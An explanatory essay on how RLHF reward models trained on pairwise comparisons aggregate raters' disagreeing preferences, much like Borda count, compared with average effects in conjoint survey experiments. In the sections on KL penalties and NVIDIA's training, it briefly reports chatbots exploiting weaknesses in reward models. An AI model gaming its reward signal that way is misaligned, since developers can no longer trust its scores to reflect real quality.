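# What pairwise comparison data can and cannot reveal about the values of human raters

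## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and conjoint experiments

Pairwise comparison measures preferences by showing a person two options and asking them to pick the better one. Psychologists have used it since the 1920s, and market researchers and political scientists took it up later. Since the late 2010s, developers of AI chatbots have also trained their systems on such choices, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people called raters choose between two responses to the same prompt. Survey researchers use a closely related method, the conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two profiles, such as those of political candidates, whose attributes the researcher has set at random.

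Researchers in both fields try to infer what people value from their choices. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that "value" means a number in the equations of reinforcement learning and a moral principle almost everywhere else. They regard a reward model, the component that a developer trains on raters' choices, as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values.

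### From a rater's screen to a trained chatbot

A developer takes a language model that can already continue a text and first trains it further on example responses that people have written. This method is limited because good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single correct response to imitate. Most people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

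*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models, as its running example. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a current source because political positions change. The rater preferred GPT-4's response. For training, the comparison is reduced to a prompt, a winner and a loser, so an analyst cannot tell from it whether the rater cared about the right name, the full sentence or the caveat.

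The developer then builds the reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number, the reward score. The model represents a prompt and response together as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and fitting the weights amounts to a logistic regression on the difference between the winner's list and the loser's. In practice, developers usually adjust the whole network.

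Suppose partway through training the model gives the Ramaphosa response a score of 2 and the Zuma response a score of 1. Under the formula in the next subsection, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a rater picks Ramaphosa. The logistic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. The rater picked Ramaphosa, so the loss is 0.31. It would have been 1.31 if the rater had picked Zuma. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons by raising winners' scores and lowering losers' scores. The adjustment is largest where the model gave the rater's choice a low probability.

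The developer then optimises the chatbot against the score. In this step the chatbot is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. The aim is a high average score minus a penalty for moving away from the model that the developer started with:

average reward score − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the penalty's weight. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift towards text that exploits weaknesses in the reward model and is no better for people.

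The exact solution to this objective, which real training only approximates, multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/τ) and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the best policy with τ = 1 produces them in a ratio of 73 to 27, which is how the raters would split. With τ = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. A moderate preference among raters can therefore become near-certainty in the chatbot, which is one reason it matters exactly what the score measures.

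Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids training an explicit reward model by rearranging that solution to express a response's score in terms of the trained policy. The score equals τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The developer puts this expression into the same logistic loss and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

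### The Bradley–Terry model

The formula that links scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the two responses score 2 and 1, the probability that the rater prefers the first is 0.73, and it is the same if they score 102 and 101. No number of comparisons could distinguish these two sets of scores, so the zero point is a convention.

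Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the predictions. A score of 5 for a poem and 3 for some tax advice is therefore not, by itself, evidence that raters liked the poem more. Stretching the scores does change the predictions. Scores of 4 and 2 would predict that raters choose the higher-scored response 88% of the time, which can be checked against the data.

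The idea goes back at least to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option produces an impression that varies around a typical level from one occasion to the next, and that people pick whichever option makes the stronger impression at the time. In one of his first applications of the model, he studied moral judgment by asking students which of two crimes was more serious. Thurstone used the normal curve instead of the logistic curve in the formula above, but the two are hard to tell apart in most data.

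Ernst Zermelo derived the logistic version in 1929 to rate chess players in tournaments where not everyone had played everyone else. He gave each player a positive strength and set a player's chance of winning equal to their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Writing each strength as e^score gives the formula above. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952 as a method for analysing experiments in which judges compare items in pairs. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other options are available, which is why statisticians often add his name to the model.

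### What human comparisons still do in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers three sources: reward models trained on preferences, automatic rules that check whether a final answer matches a known one, and language models that act as judges. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the developers of this Chinese model combine rules with two kinds of learned reward model and use responses by human experts as anchors for style.

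In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic writes that it engages workers through data platforms to improve its models by "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", so people still choose between responses. The passage does not specify how much training relies on their choices rather than on AI feedback or automatic checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the operation involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges with a model between May 2025 and April 2026, but the number of recorded comparisons could be very different.

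NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes the training of the company's 2026 model in more detail. NVIDIA first ran a long stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, covering mathematics, code, tool use and many other areas. It then trained more than ten specialised "teacher" models and merged their skills into one model. It trained the chat teacher through RLHF with a generative reward model, which is a language model that takes two responses, reasons about them in writing, and then outputs a score for each and a ranking.

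People's choices enter this process indirectly, as training data for the reward model. For a smaller model in the same family, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists three sources of training data for the generative reward model: human-annotated comparisons from HelpSteer3, some of the votes that visitors cast on the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena, and a synthetic set on safety. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports the same mixture. Its reward model compares every pair of responses that the chatbot generates for a prompt during RLHF, and makes far more comparisons than the people whose choices trained it.

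NVIDIA prefers judges that reason to plain Bradley–Terry models because they generalise better and are harder to exploit. But it also reports that larger and more capable chatbots increasingly find weaknesses in the reward model, and that substantial failures remain even with these judges.

Not every "preference pair" records a person's preference. NVIDIA trained the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) on 82,000 pairs, 50,000 of them from HelpSteer3 and its predecessor HelpSteer2. It created others by having a stronger model write a deliberately bad response and a weaker model write a good one, so the preferred response was chosen in advance. Anyone using such a dataset to study raters has to remove those pairs first.

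### Conjoint experiments

Survey researchers faced a similar problem from the other direction: people choose between things that differ in many ways at once, and the researcher wants to know which differences mattered. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, asked 503 online respondents to choose between hypothetical Democrats who might run against President Trump in 2020. The computer filled in ten attributes for each candidate by lottery. Eight of them might have come out like this:

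| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 45 | 61 |
| Gender | Female | Male |
| Race or ethnicity | White | Black |
| Previous occupation | High school teacher | Business executive |
| Military service | None | Navy |
| Political experience | Governor | Small-city mayor |
| Government healthcare | For all Americans | For those who choose it over private plans |
| Climate policy | Tax on fossil fuels | Promote renewables, allow fossil fuels |

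Each respondent went through 15 such tables. For each table, they picked one candidate and rated both from 1 to 7.

The name "conjoint" comes from "conjoint measurement", a branch of mathematical psychology that Luce and John Tukey founded in 1964. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the approach into marketing in 1971, where it flourished because having customers judge a car or a hotel on paper is far cheaper than building prototypes. Political scientists mostly began using it in the 2010s, after computer-run surveys had made full randomisation cheap. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) grounded the method in the modern theory of causal inference and came with free software for running it.

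The candidate experiment by Hainmueller and colleagues shows why some averaging is unavoidable. Six attributes with six levels each and two with two levels make 186,624 possible candidates. The 311 respondents saw six pairs each, or 3,732 profiles, which is about 2% of the number of possible candidates. Almost none of the possible pairs were compared. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore proposed a different estimand (the quantity an analysis is meant to estimate), the average marginal component effect, or AMCE.

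The AMCE of military service is the average change in a candidate's chance of being chosen when military service goes from "none" to "served" and everything else stays the same. The average covers every combination of candidate and opponent, weighted by how often each occurs. Nobody can measure all these changes directly. But because the attributes were assigned at random, profiles with and without service are alike on average in every other respect, so in the basic design a simple difference between their rates of being chosen estimates the AMCE. Political scientists disagree about what such an average implies about majorities.

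Conjoint experiments closely parallel chatbot training. A profile corresponds to a response, an attribute to a feature of the text such as its length or a caveat, and a survey respondent to a rater. In both cases, each data point is a forced choice between two bundles of features.

The main difference is that conjoint researchers randomise attributes, while the features of a chatbot response usually come together, however the model happened to write them. GPT-4's response about South Africa was correct, but it was also longer, more polite and more cautious than its rival. The effects of such features, which Hainmueller and colleagues call "aliased", cannot be separated. A conjoint researcher would have written the Ramaphosa and Zuma responses each with and without the caveat, then chosen at random which versions to pair. Drawing responses at random from a chatbot would not separate the features,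 because each draw selects a whole response.

The analyses also rest on different assumptions. Estimating an AMCE requires no theory of how people decide, because the average is well defined whether they weigh every attribute or decide on just one. A Bradley–Terry reward model assumes a particular link between scores and choices. This difference is partly due to purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, whose task is to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, whose task is to act in it. A reward model can work tolerably well for control and still be poorly suited to inference.

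### Rankings, strength of preference and votes

A choice reveals which option a person prefers, but not how much more they value it than the other. To measure this too, some conjoint surveys ask for ratings from 1 to 7, and HelpSteer3 has annotators mark each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Even then, two raters with equally strong preferences may use the scale differently, one marking "much better" and the other "slightly better".

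The distinction matters once raters disagree. Say that five raters compare responses A, B and C. Three rank A first, B second and C last. The other two rank B first, C second and A last.

- A majority preference is what more than half of the raters choose in a direct comparison. Here a majority prefers A to B, with a choice share (the fraction who pick A) of three in five.
- A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a direct majority vote. A is the Condorcet winner, since it also beats C by three to two.
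- The average win rate, or Borda score, is the chance that a random rater prefers an option to an opponent drawn at random from the comparison distribution, meaning the probabilities with which options come up for comparison. If both opponents are equally likely, A scores 60% and B scores 70%, because everyone prefers B to C.
- Mean utility is the average, over raters, of how much each one values an option, strength included.

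B has a higher average win rate than A, even though A wins the majority vote in each of its pairings. When all pairs are compared equally often, fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank options by average win rate.

If three of five raters choose A over B and the other two choose B over A, either option could have the higher mean utility. Put values on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume, generously, that the scale means the same thing to everyone. If the three raters value A at 9 and B at 2, and the other two value A at 1 and B at 3, then A has the higher mean, 5.8 to 2.4. If instead the three value A at 5 and B at 4, and the other two value A at 0 and B at 9, then B has the higher mean, 6 to 3.

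## Working out what a fitted reward score measures

If the five raters who compared A, B and C represent a whole population, 60% of people rank the three options A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and everyone chooses B over C.

No set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces those three numbers. A does equally well against B and C, which would require B and C to have the same score. But B always beats C, which would require an infinite gap between them. Training still returns three scores, because it minimises the loss whether or not the minimum is a good fit.

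Developers usually read fitted reward scores as estimates of how good each response is and attribute disagreement among raters to noise. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when raters actually want different things, fitting one score per response amounts to choosing a voting rule. The paper identifies the rule using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this rule ranks responses by their average win rates.

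### Why the scores follow average win rates

The proof is short and covers an idealised case with one prompt, a fixed list of responses, unlimited comparisons spread evenly across all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

Start with a single pair. Let p be the share of raters who choose A over B, and let q be the chance that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to that choice. The average logistic loss on the pair is

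−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Now raise r(A) slightly and leave the other scores alone. On the logistic curve, q grows at the rate q(1 − q). Putting that into the derivative of the loss and cancelling leaves a very simple slope:

q − p

If the model predicts that A beats B half the time and A actually wins 60% of the time, the slope of the loss with respect to A's score is −0.1, so raising A's score lowers the loss.

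A's score affects only the comparisons that involve A. The slope of the total loss is therefore the sum of q − p over all of A's opponents. At the minimum this sum must be zero, since otherwise a small change in r(A) would lower the loss further. Dividing by the number of opponents gives

fitted average win rate of A = observed average win rate of A

and the same holds for every other response.

Because the fitted and observed average win rates are equal, ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by observed average win rate. To show this, we count each response as tying with itself, which adds one half to both sides before averaging and changes nothing else. Let f(t) be the average chance that a response with score t beats a response drawn from the full list. Then A's observed average win rate is f(r(A)) and B's is f(r(B)). Every term in f increases with t, so f does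 too. Therefore, A has a higher score than B exactly when A has a higher average win rate.

The proof holds even if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe the raters, and the shares p can come from people who disagree completely. If some responses come up more often than others, the same argument gives a weighted average, so the ranking can depend on which responses the developer samples.

It matters whether a reward model is free to give each response any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. It shows that such a model can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other, which ranking by average win rate would never do.

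### The fitted scores for A, B and C

Only differences between scores matter, so we can set A's score to 0. The best-fitting scores for B and C are then 0.305 and −1.241.

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model's averages match the data exactly, as the proof requires, at 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. But its individual predictions are all wrong by about 18 percentage points. It predicts that 58% of raters choose B over A, when in fact 60% choose A. It also overestimates how often A beats C, and the two errors cancel in A's average. More comparisons would not help, because these predictions already assume unlimited data.

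The mistake grows when the developer optimises the chatbot. Suppose A and B start out equally likely. With a penalty weight of τ = 1, the optimised chatbot produces B about 1.4 times as often as A. With τ = 0.1, it produces B 21 times as often, although most raters would have picked A.

The scores alone don't show this problem, but an analyst could catch it by comparing the model's predictions with the raw choice shares for each pair. Large chatbot datasets rarely allow this comparison because few pairs have enough labels to give a reliable share.

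These scores are finite only because some raters put C above A. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary on Ernst Zermelo's chess paper, gives the general condition, which Lester Ford stated in 1957. For every way of dividing the players into two groups, someone in the second group must have beaten someone in the first. Here A sometimes beats B, B beats C, and C sometimes beats A, so the condition holds. If C never won, its best-fitting score would be minus infinity.

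The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the loss equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. This keeps the scores finite. It also keeps them in the same order, because the term it adds to the slope increases with the score.

### From chess tables to reward models

Zermelo (1929) proved in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* that if all the players have met equally often, his fitted strengths rank them in the same order as their total points. The organiser of a complete tournament could therefore get the ranking from the points table without fitting the model.

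According to Glickman, Ford proved this again independently in 1957. In 1963 Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber added a kind of converse: among models of this type, only the logistic one always agrees with the points table. The rule therefore follows from the curve Zermelo chose, apparently without giving a reason.

Halpern and colleagues point out that the early versions of the theorem all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Under that assumption, the stronger player has the higher score, wins more than half of the direct games and has the better average, so there is no need to ask which of these the score tracks. They can rank the players differently only when the assumption fails.

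Halpern and colleagues find the statement closest to their own in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009). Jean-Charles de Borda proposed Borda voting in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below them. Dividing a candidate's total points by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives the candidate's average win rate.

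Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the result to RLHF. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, or momentary lapses of judgement. They prove that Bradley–Terry training averages over hidden context by Borda count.

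*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler version of the proof without the penalty. It uses the same pattern of preferences as the example above, with colours in place of letters. With five voters, the Borda points are 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C.

Rawat concludes that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The score reflects a rule for combining preferences, which the developer chooses, knowingly or not, by selecting a sampling scheme and a loss function.

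### The case for B and the case against

Putting B first is not obviously a mistake. No rater ranks B last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. A developer who has to give everyone the same chatbot might well want that.

The standard objection is that the same rule favours bland options. A distinctive response that many people love and many dislike can lose to one that everyone finds tolerable. If raters were split over whether a blunt answer was refreshing or rude, a cautious answer could get the highest score even if few raters liked it best.

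The economist Eric Maskin defends Borda count on other grounds. Kenneth Arrow required that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin considers this too strict because it prevents a voting rule from taking any account of how strongly people feel. He proposes a weaker condition and shows that Borda count is the only voting rule that meets it along with several axioms that nearly all voting rules satisfy.

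The example shows how rankings could indicate the strength of a preference. The 60% of raters who prefer A to B rank A directly above B, while the 40% who prefer B to A rank C between the two. If a two-place gap means a preference twice as strong as a one-place gap, the minority's 40 counts as 80 against the majority's 60, and B should win.

This inference looks weak for chatbot responses, since C may be in the list only because the language model happened to generate it. C's position between B and A suggests that the minority makes finer distinctions in that region, but it is poor evidence of how much they care.

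Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count. Suppose that a third of A's supporters, or 20% of all raters, falsely say that they prefer C to B. B's share against C drops from 100% to 80%, and its average win rate drops to 60%, the same as A's. If slightly more of them do this, A comes first. Paid raters seldom know enough about other people's choices to try it, so it is probably a greater concern on public voting sites, where a group could coordinate.

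### When the order matches mean utility

Many people would like a reward score to track mean utility, so that the chatbot produces whatever does the most good for raters on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the scores rank responses in the same order as mean utility does.

Each rater's utility for a response is the average over all raters plus that rater's own deviation. The theorem requires the deviations for different responses to be independent draws from the same distribution. It also requires two deviations to sometimes be close together, a mild condition that normal and uniform distributions satisfy.

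Suppose A has a higher mean utility than B. When each is compared with the same third response, the deviations have the same spread, so A wins at least as often as B. When A and B are compared directly, the deviations favour each equally often, so A's higher mean makes it win more often than B. A therefore has the higher average win rate and, by the earlier proof, the higher score.

This assumption fits careless slips and passing moods fairly well, but it fits differences in taste or values much less well. "The same distribution" means that raters disagree equally about every response. "Independent" rules out, for example, a group of raters who like every short answer and dislike every long one. The order can still match mean utility when these conditions fail, but it isn't guaranteed to.

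Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This makes things slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

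Suppose 80% of users are high-income and lose 1 unit of utility from a mention of the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises mean utility by 3.2, but only 20% of users choose the response that does so. With just two responses, the fit reproduces that share exactly, so the response with the grant scores 1.39 below the other, because ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. If the two responses started out equally likely, the chatbot would mention the grant one time in five with τ = 1 and about one time in a million with τ = 0.1.

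The score gap would be the same whether low-income students gained 2 units or 2,000, but if they gained 2, leaving the grant out really would have the higher mean utility. In general, no method can recover mean utility from such choices alone.

The example relies on comparing utility between people, so someone who rejects such comparisons can reject the verdict. The comparison is easy to accept here because one group loses a few seconds of reading and the other may lose the means to attend college.

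The problem can arise even when the majority prefers the response with the higher mean utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with a second example, which has three responses, X, Y and Z.

| Response | Utility | Mean utility | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
| Y | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

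X has by far the highest mean utility, and 60% of raters choose it over either alternative. In every pair, the majority picks the response with the higher mean. Yet Y gets the highest fitted score, because more raters prefer Y to Z than prefer X to Z. A developer who optimised for these scores would therefore choose Y, which is worse than X by both majority preference and mean utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theory in a simulation. They labelled each option with a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. An option at 0.8 or above had a utility of either double its number or zero, with equal probability. Each option's mean utility therefore equalled its number, so the best options on average were the risky ones near 1.

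Ranking the options by average win rate gives a very different order. An option at 0.9 loses to nearly every safe option half the time, so it has the same average win rate as an option at 0.4. The scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted to the simulated choices closely followed the win rates and differed from mean utility.

### How average win rates compress strong preferences

The gap between the two measures has a neat general description, which Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove. For each rater, convert the utility of a response into a percentile: the share of responses on the list that the rater values less, with ties counting half. Then

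average win rate of A = average over raters of A's percentile

mean utility of A = average over raters of A's utility

(The list includes A itself, as in the proof above.) The two formulas differ only in the conversion to percentiles, which discards the distances between responses. A rater's favourite gets the same percentile whether it beats the runner-up narrowly or by a wide margin.

If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, converting them to percentiles hardly affects ordinary differences but flattens extreme ones. A response of average quality is at the 50th percentile. A response one standard deviation better is at the 84th, a gain of 34 points. Moving from two standard deviations above average to three adds only about 2 points, from the 98th percentile to just under the 100th. The same happens at the bottom of the scale, so a response that a rater finds appalling scores only slightly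 lower than one that the rater merely dislikes.

Suppose a response is three standard deviations above average for 20% of raters and half a standard deviation below average for the other 80%. Its mean utility is 0.2 standard deviations above average, but its average win rate is only 45%, with about 20 points coming from the first group and about 25 from the second. A response that every rater places exactly at the average would have a win rate of 50% and so score higher. The Pell Grant information is like the first response.

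Whether the compression is a flaw depends on who holds the extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme views could be quite dangerous. A few fanatics who would be overjoyed by a piece of propaganda can greatly raise its mean utility, but their numbers limit their effect on its average win rate. The same limit applies to students who badly need financial aid.

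One alternative is to collect ratings instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters reported their utilities directly, ordinary least-squares regression would recover mean utility even with hidden context. But raters may use the scale differently, and a rater can gain influence by exaggerating. Another alternative is to keep the comparisons and estimate a distribution of scores for each response, which at least shows where raters disagree.

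### Fitting to majority votes instead

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent projects deliberately discard the exact split because they regard it as noise.

The earlier proof explains why. The majority vote turns each share p into 1 or 0, so a response's average win rate becomes the fraction of its direct majority votes that it wins. Ranking options by the number of majority votes they win is called the Copeland rule, after Arthur Copeland, who proposed it in 1951. In the main example, A wins two votes, B wins one and C wins none, so A now comes first even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

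Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove this for any number of responses and recommend the method when several raters label each pair. They show that the method always ranks a Condorcet winner first, if one exists. It also ranks X first in the second example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, as mean utility does.

The sizes of the scores, however, no longer mean much. A Condorcet winner wins every comparison after the majority vote, so its best-fitting score is infinite, and only a penalty or an early end to training keeps it finite. In the example, A actually beats B 60% of the time. A penalty with λ = 0.1 on the summed loss gives A, B and C scores of 1.76, 0 and −1.76, and the model predicts that A beats B 85% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the scores are 3.39, 0 and −3.39, and the prediction rises to 97%. The gap between A and B therefore depends mostly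 on the choice of λ.

The Copeland rule also treats a 51–49 split as if it were unanimous. This makes matters worse in the Pell Grant example, because the 20% of users who wanted the information disappear from the data before training starts.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF often follows the Copeland rule already. Developers usually pay for only one label per pair, so every recorded share is 1 or 0. If the recorded labels contain a response that beats all the others, the fitted reward will rank it first. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice despite its theoretical defects.

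The theorem is correct, but the "majority" in it is a single person. Suppose a different randomly chosen rater labels each of the three pairs in the main example. B always beats C, and it also beats A 40% of the time, so B comes first with probability 40%. A beats both of the others with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score. B therefore comes first slightly more often than A, even though A is the Condorcet winner in the population. If one randomly chosen rater labels all three pairs, A comes first 60% of the time.

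A reward model also learns from many thousands of prompts. Where similar disagreements recur across prompts and the model cannot fit each prompt separately, the single labels average out to roughly the original shares of 60%, 60% and 100%. The fitted scores then follow average win rates again, and B scores highest.

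## Reading average attribute effects without mistaking them for majority views

Fitted reward scores rank responses by average win rate, and the AMCE applies similar averaging to single attributes. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, define it for candidates with three attributes, each either present (1) or absent (0). For the first attribute, the definition is

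AMCE = E[ Y(1, b, c against a′, b′, c′) − Y(0, b, c against a′, b′, c′) ]

Y is 1 if a voter picks the first candidate and 0 if the voter picks the opponent. The letters b and c stand for the first candidate's other attributes, and a′, b′ and c′ for the opponent's. E is the average over voters and all randomly drawn attributes.

Only the first candidate's first attribute changes between the two terms, and the opponent's first attribute is random. If the attribute is gender, the AMCE is a woman's chance of winning against a random opponent, who may be a woman or a man, minus a man's chance against the same kind of opponent. Bansak and colleagues note that some applied work has confused this difference with the chance that a woman beats a man.

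An AMCE can be smaller than the vote gap in direct contests. Suppose a coin flip decides each candidate's gender, and women get 56.25% of the votes when they face men. Half of a woman's opponents are women, and in those contests women average 50% by definition. Women therefore get 53.1% of votes overall and men get 46.9%. The AMCE is the difference, 6.25 percentage points, while the gap in direct contests between women and men is 12.5 points.

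### A positive effect for a pledge that most voters oppose

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that an attribute can have a positive AMCE even when most people dislike it and every respondent chooses rationally. This can happen because the AMCE combines people's preferences by Borda count. Political scientists often read a positive AMCE as a sign that most people like the attribute.

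Bansak and colleagues, who defend the AMCE, accept this. They credit Abramson and colleagues with the proof for experiments in which all attributes vary independently and every level is equally likely. They then prove the result for almost any way of generating profiles, as long as the experiment draws the two profiles in a pair independently. In general, an attribute's AMCE is the average win rate of profiles with it minus the average win rate of profiles without it.

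An example from their paper, with three types of voter and eight possible candidates, shows how the sign can mislead. The original labels the attributes only with letters. Here they stand for a pledge to keep a rural hospital open, experience in office, and membership of the governing party. The three right-hand columns give each type's ranking, with 1 as the favourite.

| Hospital pledge | Experience | Governing party | Locals (30%) | Government supporters (40%) | Opposition supporters (30%) |
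|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Yes | No | No | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| No | Yes | No | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| No | No | No | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Locals rank every candidate who makes the pledge above every candidate who doesn't. The other two types look at party first and experience second. They consider the pledge only to break a tie, and then they prefer the candidate who hasn't made it, perhaps because of the cost.

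If all eight candidates are equally likely, moving up one place in a voter's ranking means beating one more of the eight possible opponents, which is worth 12.5 percentage points. Locals rank candidates with the pledge at 2.5 on average and those without it at 6.5. The gap is four places, so the pledge raises a candidate's chance of getting a local's vote by 50 points. The other two types rank candidates with the pledge at 5 on average and those without it at 4, so it lowers a candidate's chance with them by 12.5 points. Weighting by the size of each group gives

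AMCE of the pledge = 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 12.5 = +6.25 points

Yet when two candidates differ only in the pledge, the one who makes it loses by 70% to 30%.

The table below shows the same calculation for the other attributes. The last column counts direct majority votes between each candidate with the attribute and each candidate without it.

| Attribute | Voters who prefer it, other things equal | AMCE | Majority votes won |
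|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital pledge | 30% | +6.25 | 10 of 16 |
| Experience | 100% | +25 | 14 of 16 |
| Governing party | 70% | +8.75 | 10 of 16 |

The pledge and the governing party have similar AMCEs and win the same number of elections, although 30% of voters favour the pledge and 70% favour the governing party. An analyst who saw only the AMCEs could not tell which had majority support.

### What an AMCE implies about the number of supporters

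An AMCE still gives some information about the share of people who favour an attribute. Abramson and colleagues show how to bound that share and describe conditions under which the AMCE has the same sign as the majority preference. In a simple design like this one, with two equally likely levels for each attribute, bounds follow from the range of effects a single voter can have.

Suppose each voter either favours the pledge in every pair of otherwise identical candidates or opposes it in every such pair. A voter who favours it must rank candidates with the pledge between one and four places higher, on average, than those without it, so the effect on that voter's choices is between +12.5 and +50 points. For a voter who opposes the pledge, the effect is between −12.5 and −50 points.

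Let s be the share who favour the pledge. The AMCE is largest if supporters care as much as possible and opponents as little as possible, and smallest in the reverse case:

12.5s − 50(1 − s) ≤ AMCE ≤ 50s − 12.5(1 − s)

With an AMCE of 6.25, the share of supporters, s, must lie between 30% and 90%. In the example, s is 30%, the lowest possible value.

The bounds widen as the experiment adds attributes, because a voter who has a preference about an attribute can then give it even less weight. With eight attributes of two levels each, there are 256 possible candidates. An AMCE of 6.25 points is then compatible with any share from 13% to 100%, and an AMCE of 2 points with almost any share at all.

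In designs of this kind, an AMCE above 25 points guarantees that a majority favours the attribute. A smaller AMCE still has the same sign as the majority preference if supporters and opponents care about the attribute equally on average. A minority can reverse the sign only if its average effect exceeds the majority's by a larger factor than the majority outnumbers it. Here opponents outnumber supporters by 7 to 3, a factor of about 2.3, but the locals' effect is four times as large.

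Abramson and colleagues also interpret the AMCE within a particular model of how people vote, and find that its sign can still oppose the majority's preference.

### Why strong minorities count in an election

Bansak and colleagues reply that real candidates almost never differ in just one respect, so voters weigh what they like about each candidate against what they dislike. How much each attribute matters to them therefore affects the election result.

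Their main example is handedness. Suppose every voter would prefer the candidate who shared their dominant hand if the candidates were otherwise identical. Most people are right-handed, so a measure that counted supporters would show an overwhelming majority for right-handedness, possibly larger than for any policy. But nobody would give up a policy they cared about for it, so its AMCE would be close to zero.

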